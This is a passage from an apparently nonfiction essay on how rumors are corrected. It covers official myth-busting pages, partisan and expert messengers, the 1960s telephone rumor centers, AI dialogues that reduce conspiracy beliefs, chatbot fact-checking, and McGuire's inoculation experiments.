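Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) began publishing "myth-busters", shareable graphics that each corrected a single claim. Emily Vraga and Leticia Bode tested one about hot baths in an experiment published in 2021. People who saw the graphic were less likely to hold a false belief about the science behind the claim, and the effect lasted more than a week. But they were no less likely to think that hot baths prevented the disease. It made no difference whether the WHO or an anonymous Facebook user had posted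 the graphic.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a similar format for its coronavirus page in 2020 and again after Hurricane Helene in 2024. One rumor about Helene was that survivors would get only $750. FEMA explained that this was a first payment for urgent needs and that people could apply for more. In October 2024, the agency briefly changed how its staff worked in parts of North Carolina because of reported threats. Nobody knows how many threats there would have been without the page, so they don't prove that it failed, but counting its answers or visitors can't show that it worked.

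Media coverage is a slightly better measure than page views. *COVID-19–Related Rumor Content, Transmission, and Clarification Strategies in China* compared news reports before and after health authorities refuted four rumors. For the rumor that the herbal remedy Shuanghuanglian prevented COVID-19, the share of reports that carried the rumor fell from 80 to 12.5 percent. The share also fell for two other rumors, from 94 to 24 percent and from 14 to 8 percent, but for the fourth it rose from 11 to 60.5 percent.

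The falling shares are only partly reassuring. Reports carrying the herbal remedy rumor rose from 534 before the refutation to 5,685 afterwards, and their share fell only because total coverage grew faster. The refutation may have drawn attention to the subject, or the pandemic may have done so anyway. Neither the shares nor the totals measure what readers believed.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American elections from attack, opened a page called Rumor Control in 2020. It had renamed the page by October 2022, according to *CISA underscores election efforts ahead of November* (Friedman, 2022). In the January 2025 version, CISA's *Election Security Rumor vs. Reality*, each entry gives the fact first, then the rumor, then a longer explanation with links to laws and other sources, whereas the wartime Boston Herald put the rumor first.

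One entry concerns the rumor that poll workers gave some voters Sharpie pens so that machines would reject their ballots. CISA explains that the ink may bleed through, but that many ballots have offset columns so the bleed-through doesn't matter. It adds that officials can count a damaged ballot by hand. The answer accounts for what voters saw, which makes it more useful than a flat denial.

CISA also states that the page isn't meant for claims about a particular place, which leaves a rumor about ballots in one county to local election officials. CISA's general explanation might still help with hundreds of local versions of the same story, but a resident who has heard about a truck at a particular warehouse will probably want to know about that truck.

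An official rumor page also depends on the politicians who oversee the agency running it. In November 2020 President Trump dismissed CISA's director, Chris Krebs, whose agency had been refuting fraud claims that Trump was promoting. After Trump returned to office, CISA lost staff and money and was largely absent from the November 2025 elections in several states, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025). State election officials had gradually come to trust the agency enough to defend it in public, but Votebeat (2026) found that many of them now considered that trust gone.

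CISA, which once answered rumors about election fraud, now has a credibility problem with election officials. By June 2026 some of them regarded its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), as a threat. In OPB's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (2026), Matt Crane, who represents Colorado's county clerks, complained that the department's point person for elections had a long history of spreading election misinformation. He said he could no longer advise his counties to work with the department. CISA held a call with state officials about the midterms in August 2026, but Landers and Adams, in *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*, described it as one of the agency's first broad efforts to reach them.

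### When a correction damages other beliefs

Official corrections can also fail when they are not contested. *The effects of corrective information about disease epidemics and outbreaks* (Carey, Chi and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments in Brazil on Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause birth defects, and on yellow fever. In a national survey, more than 60 percent of Brazilians falsely believed that genetically modified mosquitoes spread Zika.

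The Zika corrections did not reduce the false beliefs they addressed, and they made people's other beliefs about the disease less accurate, according to Dartmouth's *Lessons Learned From Addressing Myths About Zika and Yellow Fever Outbreaks* (2020). Corrections about yellow fever worked better, but none of the corrections changed support for mosquito control or people's intentions to protect themselves.

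Brazilians knew yellow fever much better than Zika, which may explain the difference. Someone who knows little about a new disease may hear that one of their beliefs is wrong and start doubting the rest, including the correct ones. That would be a real example of what "Message B" did in the invented table earlier, which was to make people more skeptical of true and false claims alike. The experiments didn't test this explanation directly, and two diseases are too few to establish it.

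### How much the source matters

In general, people believe official and expert sources more than their peers. *Infodemics and health misinformation*, a review of earlier reviews, describes a meta-analysis in which corrections had stronger effects when they came from experts. Corrections also had a larger effect when the false claim came from a news agency (d = 0.48) than when it came from a peer (d = 0.24). Most rumors come from peers, so the smaller figure is the relevant one. In *Understanding the Relationship Between Official and Social Information About Infectious Disease*, an experiment on hepatitis C, official information changed people's stated beliefs much more than information from other people did, even when other people kept contradicting it.

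Neither result shows what happens when people distrust the official source. Bruns, Dessart and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, tested this with 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland. Participants saw misinformation about climate change or COVID-19, and some also received a warning beforehand or a correction afterwards. Only some of these warnings and corrections named the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, as their source.

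On average, naming the Commission as the source made no difference to how well corrections worked. But among people with little trust in the European Union, corrections that named the Commission did less to reduce the credibility of the misinformation. That was the only harmful effect of this kind the researchers found, so it could be a chance result. Several of the researchers work for the Commission, which has an interest in finding that its name does no harm. If the effect is real, it gives agencies a reason to leave their names off corrections, but a government that did so would be using the method that the Active Measures Working Group existed to expose.

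### A Republican on "death panels"

Another way to overcome distrust is to find a messenger the audience would not expect to defend the truth. Sarah Palin, the former Republican vice-presidential candidate, published her claim about President Obama's "death panels" on August 7, 2009. Within a week, 86 percent of Americans had heard about it, and a poll that month found that 30 percent believed it.

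Adam Berinsky tested denials of this rumor in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*. In May 2010, two months after the health care law passed, he randomly assigned 1,701 Americans to read one of four news stories or none. The first story quoted opponents of the law who warned of death panels. The second added a correction with statements from the American Medical Association and AARP, an organization for older Americans. The other two each added a politician's denial to the second story's text, one from Senator Johnny Isakson, a Republican, and the other from Representative Earl Blumenauer, a Democrat. Both had helped draft the provision on end-of-life counseling that the rumor distorted.

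Berinsky then asked whether the law required elderly patients to meet officials to discuss options including euthanasia. About a week later, he put the same question to about 700 of the people who had passed two attention checks. The table shows the percentage who rejected the rumor.

| Story | Everyone, immediately | Careful readers, immediately | Careful readers, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
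| None | 50 | 58 | 57 |
| Rumor only | 45 | 43 | 43 |
| Rumor and nonpartisan correction | 57 | 58 | 51 |
| The same, plus Republican denial | 58 | 68 | 58 |
| The same, plus Democratic denial | 54 | 61 | 53 |

Among careful readers, the story with the Republican's denial, the best available, raised rejection of the rumor by 25 points compared with the rumor alone and by 10 points compared with no story. A week later, the advantage over no story had shrunk to 1 point, and the differences between the stories were no longer statistically significant.

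Berinsky thinks the Republican's denial worked because he had nothing to gain from it. Suppose a listener thinks the rumor has an even chance of being true. She expects a Democrat to deny it 95 percent of the time if it is false and 85 percent if it is true, so his denial raises her confidence that it is false only from 50 to about 53 percent. She expects a Republican to deny it 30 percent of the time if it is false and only 5 percent if it is true, so his denial raises her confidence to about 86 percent. The reasoning is the same whichever party she supports, and in the experiment Democrats also seemed to respond most to the Republican.

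The evidence for this is only suggestive. Berinsky found no statistically significant difference between the effects of the Republican's and the Democrat's denials, even among careful readers. Most of the change in opinion came from people who had been unsure. In the full sample, 20 percent accepted the rumor after reading it alone, compared with 19 percent after reading it with the Republican's denial.

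In a second experiment, in October 2010, Berinsky tested only the Republican denial, with 1,000 people. Forty-eight percent rejected the rumor after reading it alone, 54 percent after reading the facts without any mention of it, and 60 percent after reading the rumor and the denial together. This time acceptance also fell, from 29 percent with the rumor alone to 20 percent with the denial. Naming the rumor therefore did no worse than the Office of War Information's method of publishing facts alone. A month later the rejection rates were 47, 53 and 55 percent, and again the differences could have been due to chance.

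Berinsky also tested repetition by asking some participants to identify who had said certain lines from the story, including one about pulling the plug on Grandma. This made them read the rumor again. Among participants who had seen no denial, 42 percent of those who reread the rumor rejected it, compared with 54 percent of those who answered an unrelated question. Among those who had seen the denial, the rates were 58 and 62 percent. Only the first gap approached statistical significance. A month later the gaps were 11 and 9 points, so the effect of repetition may last longer than that of correction, but the groups were too small to be sure.

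### Republicans or safeguards on election fraud

Before the 2022 midterms, most Republicans doubted that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election fairly. In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) gave about 3,760 Americans one of three texts. One described Republican judges and officials who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud. Another was a form of prebunking, or inoculation against false claims. It used information from CISA to explain how officials secure elections and warned that people might try to mislead the reader. The third was a placebo. The table shows the percentage who then thought Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner.

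| | Placebo | Republican officials | CISA's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71.8 | 76.1 | 75.4 |
| Republicans | 32.5 | 43.8 | 38.5 |

Republican officials raised acceptance of the result among Republicans by about 11 points, and CISA's information raised it by 6. These are good results against a falsehood that fits people's existing beliefs, since the people most attached to the claim moved most. That is partly because 61 percent of all participants already gave the most accepting answer and couldn't move further. Even after the more effective text, most Republicans didn't accept the result.

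Carey and colleagues questioned the same people again in December and January. They could still detect some effects of the CISA text on beliefs about fraud, but they could no longer detect most effects of the Republican officials' statements. However, they could not show that any later effect was smaller than the original one, so the evidence that prebunking lasts longer is thin.

They repeated the comparison in Brazil after supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed government buildings. The study had 2,949 participants, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. Tech Policy Press' *Bolstering Election Credibility in the US and Brazil* reports that statements by Bolsonaro's own allies raised confidence in the 2022 election and the next one, and lowered people's estimates of how many seats in Congress were won by fraud. The statements had less consistent effects on other beliefs. Facts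 from Brazil's electoral court, again with a warning, improved every outcome the researchers measured.

In a third experiment, back in the United States, the prebunking text raised confidence only when the researchers left the warning out, which suggests that the new information about election security produced the effect. This is encouraging for agencies that can't rely on a more credible messenger, because they can still describe procedures that people didn't know about, such as how officials compare signatures or test the machines. But the American experiments ran from October 2022 to January 2023, when the federal government was still defending the 2020 count, so they don't show how people would respond to CISA's name in late 2026.

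They also don't show how many people would read the facts unprompted. In *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues studied Americans' news habits around the 2020 and 2022 elections. They found that heavily skewed online news diets were rare, but that news reports questioning claims of fraud often failed to reach the public. Some distrustful people may be easier to persuade than officials fear, but harder to reach.

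### A preacher defends Procter & Gamble

Companies have looked for unexpected allies too. In the early 1980s a rumor spread through American churches that the owners of Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, gave money to the Church of Satan. People who believed it pointed to the company's logo, a man in the moon with 13 stars. Thousands of people a month called the company to ask or complain. In 1982 it sued several people for spreading the story and obtained statements of support from religious leaders, including Jerry Falwell, a Baptist preacher who led the conservative group Moral Majority. Listeners who feared Satanism had good reason to expect Falwell to condemn the company if the story were true.

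The calls declined, and people have often credited the clergymen's denials on poor evidence. The lawsuits and news coverage came at about the same time, so nobody can separate their effects from Falwell's. Calls also measure how many people were curious or angry enough to call, not how many believed the rumor. And the rumor came back. Procter & Gamble began removing the logo from its packages in 1985 and was still pursuing people in court over the story in 2007. At best, an ally's denial suppressed the rumor for a while, which is also what Berinsky found in his experiments.

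### Finding allies in time

Officials can reach some of the people who distrust them. Republicans' beliefs shifted after they read CISA's facts, and most Europeans didn't seem to mind the Commission's name. The prospects are worst when the rumor accuses the official who is denying it, as with the AIDS story, because accepting the denial requires the trust that the rumor attacked. Patricia Turner, a scholar of African American folklore, suggested that doctors tell patients to respect the disease whatever they thought of its origin, since even a virus from a laboratory is one "you still don't want to get". This might prevent the harm without correcting the belief. *Rumors on the Agenda* (Fine, Nord and colleagues, 2025), a handbook on crisis communication, similarly recommends addressing people's concerns with empathy when government debunking fails.

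An unexpected ally can do more than a distrusted official to correct a rumor, at least at first, but the rumor may spread before the ally speaks. Most of the country had heard the "death panels" rumor within a week. Isakson responded quickly, calling the idea "nuts" in an interview three days after Palin's post, but few people heard him. Berinsky counted 52 evening news stories on five networks that mentioned death panels between 2009 and 2012, and only 10 percent included a Republican's correction. A July 2010 poll found that 33 percent of Americans believed the rumor, slightly more than in the 2009 poll, though different pollsters conducted the two.

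AI makes the shortage of surprising witnesses worse, because a chatbot can produce 37 checkable claims in one conversation, and there will never be a surprising witness to rebut each one. A Republican who often corrects Republican rumors will also probably start to look like an opponent, and then his denials will no longer surprise people.

But officials don't need an ally for every claim. Most claims that AI generates will probably reach few people, and many will be variations on one accusation. In the American experiment, the Republican judges' and officials' statements about the 2020 election still persuaded people two years later, and even lowered the number of House seats they expected fraud to decide in 2022. Agencies and newspapers could collect such statements in advance, sort them by accusation, and use software to match them to new versions of the claim. This would work best for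 recurring stories about voting machines or vaccines. For a new accusation about an unfamiliar subject, officials would still have to find a willing ally and check that the recorded denial was real, because the same AI systems can imitate the ally's voice.

Even a good collection of denials has to reach the people who have heard the claim. A news broadcast can reach them when the rumor is public. When a chatbot has argued for the claim in private with one person, the denial may also have to come in a conversation.

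## Answering people one at a time, from telephone rumor centers to AI dialogues

In the late 1960s, dozens of American cities opened rumor control centers, telephone services where people could report a rumor or ask a person whether it was true. Terry Ann Knopf counted at least 97 cities that had tried one, according to CityLab (2015). Many copied Chicago's Rumor Central, which opened in 1967 during a summer of riots. The Kerner Commission, which President Johnson appointed to study those riots, concluded that rumors had significantly aggravated tension or disorder in more than 65 percent of the cases it examined. It praised Rumor Central and advised other cities to find ways to collect and dispel rumors. Knopf thought the commission gave too much weight to rumors, which she considered a symptom of the real causes of racial violence.

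In Detroit, the city's Commission on Community Relations answered the telephones during office hours, and the police did so at night and on weekends. The city and donors funded Seattle's center, a private organization with a mostly white staff, according to KUOW's *Seattle officials feared these rumors would start race riots* (2018). Elsewhere, sheriffs, mayors' offices and high school student councils ran centers.

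### How a center handled a call

*Rumor Control During Civil Disorders* (Webb, 1969), a report for city managers, describes the Chicago system. A caller might say that she could see smoke and hear sirens. The operator looked at a wall map of the city covered with a plastic sheet, on which a clerk had marked fires in red, sniping in blue and closed streets in black. If the map showed a fire there, the operator told her so and said whether it was under control. If it didn't, the operator offered to call her back and passed a written request to a research worker.

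The research workers contacted the police at least every 20 minutes and took reports from staff in the streets. They also had a telephone directory arranged by address, so they could call random people on the block and ask whether they saw any trouble. A clerk typed up new facts and got copies to every operator within two or three minutes.

The Community Relations Service, a federal agency that mediated racial conflicts, helped some centers get reliable information. In an interview published by Civil Rights Mediation, someone who worked on these rumor lines gives the example of a caller who has heard that fifty cars are coming down the highway. Staff would find out whether this was true and tell the caller yes or no. They accepted information only from the service's own people, the police and others in authority, because reports from anybody else were hard to check.

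This worked best for a factual question that somebody could settle quickly. In Seattle, a caller reported a gang of young Black men on a street corner with clubs. The center found they were a junior baseball team waiting for a bus, according to Time. In Allport and Postman's terms, the center dispelled the rumor by removing the ambiguity.

Rumor Central faced its hardest test in April 1968, when the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. set off riots in more than 100 cities. According to Smithsonian magazine, the center reportedly took more than 35,000 calls in the following week. Time's *RAMPAGE & RESTRAINT*, written just after the riots, reported 40,000 calls in five days. Callers had heard that a mob had lynched two nuns and that the Black Power activist Stokely Carmichael had landed from a submarine in Lake Michigan.

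Chicago's rumor center began with two phone lines and ended with ten. Fifteen people at a time, including volunteers from the city's seminaries, answered them around the clock. Even if all ten lines had been open for the whole five days, 40,000 calls would have left less than two minutes for each. Callers sometimes waited hours to get through. Operators worked only two hours at a stretch because talking to frightened people exhausted them.

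A two-minute call is long enough to say whether a street is safe, but not to change a firm belief. Detroit's instructions to its staff, which Webb summarizes, show how little the centers could do for callers who didn't accept the answer. Operators were to get callers to think about where a rumor came from and why someone was spreading it. When callers repeated vague predictions of racial violence, operators read out a statement that riots were not inevitable and that repeating such rumors did no good. If the caller rejected the statement, the operator was to stop discussing it and end the call.

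Rumor Central's supervisor thought only "the bald truth" could beat a rumor, but Webb suggested that officials could fight rumors of violence with rumors of peace. His example was New York's mayor, John Lindsay, who spread the word after King's death that the city was quiet, although there had been violence that Friday night. Some observers believed this prevented arson and looting over the next three days. If so, it worked only because New Yorkers didn't know what he was doing, and a telephone center that did the same would risk losing the trust it depended on.

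### What the assessments measured

Detroit's center opened in March 1968, eight months after a riot in which 43 people died. It handled 4,294 calls in the four days from King's assassination, and Detroit had no riot. According to Pimentel's *Det(riot)ers* (2020), a history based on the city's archives, officials and local newspapers credited the center. But Chicago's center, Rumor Central, was the most admired in the country, and 11 people died in that city's riots the same week. Time suggested that the toll might have been far higher without Rumor Central, but this can't be tested. Time also reported that Black militants were the most influential peacemakers in Detroit and the other large cities that stayed quiet.

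The federal government promoted the centers without first finding out whether they worked. In June 1968 the Community Relations Service held a conference, including a tour of Rumor Central, for officials from 93 cities. In 1970 police community relations officers surveyed 45 cities for the Justice Department, recording which had centers and how they operated. The survey's author conceded that it had not evaluated the centers' effectiveness, but "intuitively concluded" that a center was probably worthwhile.

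Academic work didn't fill the gap. *Rumor control centers as intermittent organizations* (Ponting, 1973) studied the centers as a neglected type of organization, and Pimentel describes Ponting's article of the same year as an account of how the centers were organized and run. *Rumor and Gossip* (Rosnow and Fine, 1976) based its guidelines for rumor centers on the wartime clinics, but nobody had measured the clinics' effect on belief.

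That left the number of calls as the main evidence. Pimentel's figures for Detroit show how quickly it fell:

| Period | Average calls per day |
|---|---|
| March 13–19, 1968 | 118 |
| March 22–April 3, 1968 | 43 |
| April 4–7, 1968, after King's assassination | 1,074 |
| April 14–30, 1968 | 21 |
| May–July 1968 | 17 |
| August–December 1968 | 1 |
| 1969 | 2 |

The drop could mean that people were hearing fewer rumors, that they had better sources, or that they had stopped trusting the center. Pimentel attributes part of it to the return of newspapers after a strike ended in August 1968. But calls had already fallen about 85 percent by then, partly because the center was no longer a novelty. Robert Kennedy's assassination that June brought only 69 calls.

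A center could quite easily have measured belief by asking callers a week later whether they still believed the rumor, since it already took their numbers and called them back. Staff could also have compared callers who got through with those who got a busy signal, because luck largely determined who got through.

Most centers had closed by the early 1970s, when cities had less money and few people called. Seattle's lasted five years. In Detroit, officials complained that staffing the center disrupted the commission's other work, and it became hard to justify keeping staff waiting for calls. Baltimore's center survived until at least 2004, but in 1998 it got about a dozen calls a day, half of them from people asking what the service was.

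### Who didn't call

The director of Detroit's rumor center reported that calls came mainly from the white suburbs. Pimentel found 33 surviving reports that gave the caller's name and gender, and 25 of the callers were women. All the women whose address or neighborhood he could identify lived in overwhelmingly white suburbs. The sample is tiny, but it matches the director's report and accounts from other cities. Gary Alan Fine told CityLab that people who distrust the government don't call a government rumor center, and that people who can see what is happening on their own street don't need to.

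The police presence probably made this worse, since many Black residents would not have wanted to ask the police about a rumor about the police. On July 4, 1968, Seattle's center logged a complaint that nine police cars outside an elementary school in the Central District, where most of the city's Black residents lived, were encouraging people to riot and made them feel like "monkeys in cage". A center designed to refute rumors could do little for the caller if the police cars really were there. Stephen Young, a geographer who studied the Seattle records, told KUOW that the center took white people's fears seriously even when they came from invented stories, while officials largely ignored Black residents' credible fears of police violence.

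Celes King III and Luther Fuller, activists in the Los Angeles chapter of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), founded an independent rumor center in the city in 1968 because Black residents didn't believe the white press. Its volunteers went to crime scenes and protests to see for themselves. King later called it remarkably effective, though he was judging his own project. He said it closed in 1973 because newspapers and broadcasters were hiring more Black people and the government was setting up community relations offices.

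Some of the suburban callers believed the rumors they called about. On one day in March 1968, several told Detroit's center that Black militants were planning to kill white children. Callers often reported these wedge rumors as news. By inviting reports, the center therefore reached some believers that a modern tipline for checking suspicious messages would miss, but it could offer them only a prepared statement.

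### A model that answers the believer's reasons

An AI model can continue the kind of conversation that Detroit's operators had to end. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published two experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argued against that specific evidence over three rounds of conversation. A control group talked with the model about an unrelated subject.

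Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop was just as large two months later. A drop of that size would take someone from 80 to 64, so most participants still leaned toward their theory afterwards, though about one in four ended below the midpoint. The model didn't lower belief in the few theories that were true, which suggests that it helped people tell true theories from false ones and didn't just make them more doubtful. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims and rated one misleading and none false.

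The persistence is unusual. In Berinsky's research, a Republican's denial of the "death panels" rumor lost most of its advantage within a week. Participants in the AI experiments got answers to their own evidence and had to reply, which may have made the details easier to remember.

The chatbot's effect seems to have come from the facts it presented. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up in which the chatbot had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence, and a sympathetic manner alone didn't change their beliefs.

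In 2025, Esther Boissin and colleagues tested whether an AI changes people's minds because they see it as a neutral authority. They recruited 955 people who held a conspiracy belief or another poorly founded belief, told some that they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with a human expert, and varied how human the model sounded. Belief fell by similar amounts in every group. An organization that runs such a chatbot therefore doesn't need to pretend that it is a person to get this result. But the experiment didn't test a source that participants had reason to distrust, such as a police department.

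Some people do distrust the AI. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) analyzed the published transcripts from the 2024 experiments and report, in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, that resistance played a central role among the participants most invested in a theory. Several dismissed the chatbot as gullible. One told the chatbot it would accept anything written down as the truth, and another wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker."

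Costello, Pennycook and Rand had reported that the dialogues worked even on people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Both findings can be right, because average belief in that group can fall even if some members don't change their minds. The transcripts show how people resist but are a poor guide to how many do. Wardle and colleagues also say the conversation might strengthen belief among those who resist, which an average would not show.

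### Correcting a belief without teaching a skill

Allport and Postman hoped that reading refutations would give the public "rumor immunity", so that people would judge new stories better. Rani and colleagues tested a very similar idea with AI. Over a month, 67 people judged whether headline-image pairs were real or AI-generated. In each session they discussed four items with a chatbot, which used GPT-4o and web search and argued with them if they were wrong. Then they judged new items alone.

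Participants' accuracy rose by 21 percent on average with the chatbot's help. By the fourth week, however, their accuracy on new items without help was 15.3 percent lower than at the start, with a particular decline in spotting fakes. The researchers think people came to rely on the chatbot and stopped practicing their own judgment.

This is one small study. It compared people with their own earlier scores, so boredom or harder items in the last week could account for some of the fall. Each person judged only a few items per session, and spotting an AI-generated picture is a different skill from judging a rumor about a neighbor. The lack of improvement is more believable than the size of the decline, because the chatbot was designed to persuade people about the item in front of them, not to teach.

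If the result holds, a dialogue can correct a rumor, but the person will need help again with the next one. Telephone centers had the same limitation, but their operators had instructions to make callers question the source. Before giving the answer, a chatbot could ask people how they would check the claim, although this might make the correction less persuasive.

### Chatbots as fact-checkers

Many people now ask chatbots about claims on their own, outside research studies. On the social platform X, a user can tag Grok, the chatbot made by the platform's owner, under someone else's post and ask whether the post is true. Grok's reply is public, so an answer to one doubter can also reach people who believed the post.

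Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand studied about 1.7 million such requests in English to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed only about half the time, and in about one case in seven one called it true and the other false. On a sample of 100 posts, human fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64 percent of the time, and each bot agreed with them somewhat less often than that. The bots were therefore worse than professionals, but many of the posts were hard to judge.

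The same researchers found in a survey experiment that reading an AI fact-check changed people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew the fact-check came from Grok. People evidently care which company's AI answers them, even if they don't care whether the answer comes from an AI or a human expert.

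Earlier, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people political headlines with fact-checks by an early version of ChatGPT. It correctly identified 90 percent of the false headlines, but on average its answers didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when it wrongly called them false, and believed false ones more when it was unsure. When people could choose whether to see the AI's answer, those who chose to look were more likely to believe false headlines. They may already have differed from the others, so the answers weren't necessarily the cause.

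Today's models make fewer such mistakes, but the experiment shows the harm an error can do. Before their own study, Rani and colleagues tested their chatbot on 55 news items and removed the six (11 percent) it misjudged, so that participants would not see them. Ordinary users have nobody to screen out errors for them, and a chatbot that is good at changing minds will argue for its mistakes as well as for its correct answers.

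### The cost of a conversation

AI makes these conversations much cheaper. If Chicago had given each of its 40,000 callers nine minutes, the average length of the British persuasion conversations, the calls would have taken 6,000 hours, or 50 people on the phones around the clock for five days. An AI could hold the same number of conversations for $2,000, at the 5 cents of computing per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid.

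Finding people who hold the false belief costs much more. With advertising, Chen and colleagues' conversations cost $3.68 each, or about $147,000 for 40,000. If one person in five believes a rumor, and believers are as willing to talk as anyone else, each conversation with a believer costs $18.40. If one in four believers then falls below the midpoint, as in the 2024 experiments, that is about $74 for each person who no longer leans toward the rumor. The real cost would probably be higher, because people who are sure of a story have little reason to answer an advertisement offering to discuss it.

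The experiments got around this problem by paying people to take part. Without payment, an AI dialogue will tend to attract people who are already wondering, much as Detroit's center attracted worried suburbanites. Answering questions inside a chatbot that people already use removes the cost of advertising, but the people who ask are still those with some doubt.

Somebody also has to pay for the service, and whoever does will hold a record of what people believe and why. Wardle and colleagues warn that large collections of transcripts contain personal disclosures and that researchers lack shared rules for handling them. Some callers to Detroit's rumor center gave their names and home addresses to ask about a rumor, and the reports are still in an archive more than 50 years later. A health agency might run such a service under strict rules, but many people who distrust a government would not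 want to explain their suspicions to its chatbot.

### When nobody knows the answer yet

The rumor centers spent much of their effort finding out what had happened, which a chatbot that only searches the web doesn't do. Chicago's center sent staff into the streets and telephoned strangers on the block. The conspiracy theories in the 2024 experiments, by contrast, were mostly about subjects that already had a great deal of published evidence.

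During the unrest in Tampa in 1967, a deputy sheriff died, and the news agencies immediately reported that rioters had killed him. Within 30 minutes reporters learned that he had died of a heart attack, but by then, Webb writes, the city was in turmoil. If a resident could have asked a chatbot during that half hour, its search would have found several reputable news reports that rioters had killed him. The best answer would have been that nobody had established the cause of death. A model can give that answer, but someone would have had to call the hospital to find out how he died.

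So AI makes it easy to answer old or recurring rumors, because the facts are already available. For a new, local rumor, a newsroom or city office still has to send someone to look. A rumor center could have people check the facts and an AI pass them on to everyone who asks. That would eliminate busy lines, but the center would still reach only people willing to ask.

Chatbots can also spread false beliefs. When Costello and colleagues instructed one to argue for a conspiracy theory, it raised belief about as much as a chatbot arguing against one lowered it. An operator spreading a falsehood pays the same 5 cents and finds listeners more easily if the story already suits them. Callers to the Los Angeles center could know who ran it and that its volunteers had checked rumors in person. Chatbot users usually can't see the instructions behind an answer, so they have to trust whoever wrote those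 instructions.

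## Inoculation: how it works and what experiments show

Inoculation is meant to prepare people before they hear a rumor, whereas rumor clinics, official rumor pages, telephone centers and AI dialogues answer rumors that people have already started hearing. It warns people that their beliefs will be attacked, then shows them a weakened version of the attack along with a rebuttal. It is the closest thing in the research to the "rumor immunity" that Allport and Postman hoped the wartime columns had produced. Psychologists began testing it in the 1950s, on beliefs very unlike wartime rumors.

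### Hearing both sides

Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis published an early experiment in 1953, and Severin and Tankard reprint the results in *Communication Theories* (1979). Two groups heard recorded radio programs arguing that Russia was at least five years away from making atomic bombs in quantity. The one-sided program gave only the reasons for this view: the Russians lacked crucial secrets, their spies were ineffective and their industry was weak. The two-sided program also mentioned briefly that Russia had uranium mines in Siberia, many top scientists and a growing industry. A week later, half of each group heard a different speaker argue that Russia had probably developed the bomb already.

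Lumsdaine and Janis found that, among people who didn't hear the second speaker, the net share who moved toward the program's view was 64 percent for the one-sided program and 69 percent for the two-sided one. Among people who did, it was 2 percent and 61 percent. The programs had seemed about equally effective until listeners heard the opposing arguments, which almost erased the one-sided program's effect. The second speaker used some arguments that the two-sided program hadn't mentioned, which suggests that its listeners had done more than memorize a few replies. Lumsdaine and Janis described these listeners as "inoculated".

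But the second speaker had a point, because the Soviet Union had exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years before the study appeared. Inoculation protects false beliefs as well as true ones, so rumormongers can use it too. For example, they can tell listeners in advance that the newspapers will deny the story and give them reasons to think the denial is a lie.

### McGuire's truisms

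William McGuire, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, turned the medical comparison into a theory. Someone who grows up in a germ-free environment looks healthy but has no resistance to infection. McGuire thought people's most secure beliefs were in the same condition, because people avoid arguments against what they believe and so get no practice answering them. As a practical reason to care about this, Severin and Tankard mention that many American soldiers captured during the Korean War had apparently given up some of their basic beliefs rather quickly.

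To test the theory, McGuire needed beliefs that hardly anyone had heard attacked, which he called cultural truisms. In their first experiment, he and Demetrios Papageorgis used four: that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to catch tuberculosis early, that penicillin had almost always benefited mankind, that most mental illness is not contagious, and that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Students who had read no arguments about these beliefs gave them an average rating of 13.26 on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 15 (definitely true).

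The students came to two sessions, two days apart. In the first, they worked on defenses of the beliefs. A supportive defense gave reasons why the belief was true, and a refutational defense raised objections to it and answered them. In the second session, the students read strong attacks on the same beliefs.

McGuire (1961) reports a follow-up experiment in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*. He gave 168 students essays of about 600 words and told them he was developing a test of analytic ability for government staff. One truism was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. The refutational essay called this obviously true but noted that people occasionally heard misguided attacks on it. It then raised two objections, such as that yearly checkups would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialization, and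 refuted each in a paragraph. In the attack, students read that modern research was beginning to show the belief was somewhat mistaken.

McGuire had the students read the defense and the attack in the same session and varied whether the attack used the objections the essay had answered or new ones. The table shows average belief after the attack in both experiments.

| Defense before the attack | First experiment, two days apart | Follow-up, answered objections | Follow-up, new objections |
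|---|---|---|---|
| (No attack) | 13.26 | 12.44 | 12.44 |
| None | 6.64 | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Supportive | 7.39 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational | 10.33 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | – | 11.51 | 11.25 |

In the first experiment, an attack lowered an undefended belief by 6.6 points, about half its strength. The supportive defense reduced the loss only to 5.9 points, while the refutational defense reduced it to 2.9. The supportive defense had looked better before the attack. In the follow-up, it was the only defense that raised belief immediately, to 13.48, but it gave no reliable protection. Testing messages by asking people what they believe right after reading could therefore favor one that protects them less.

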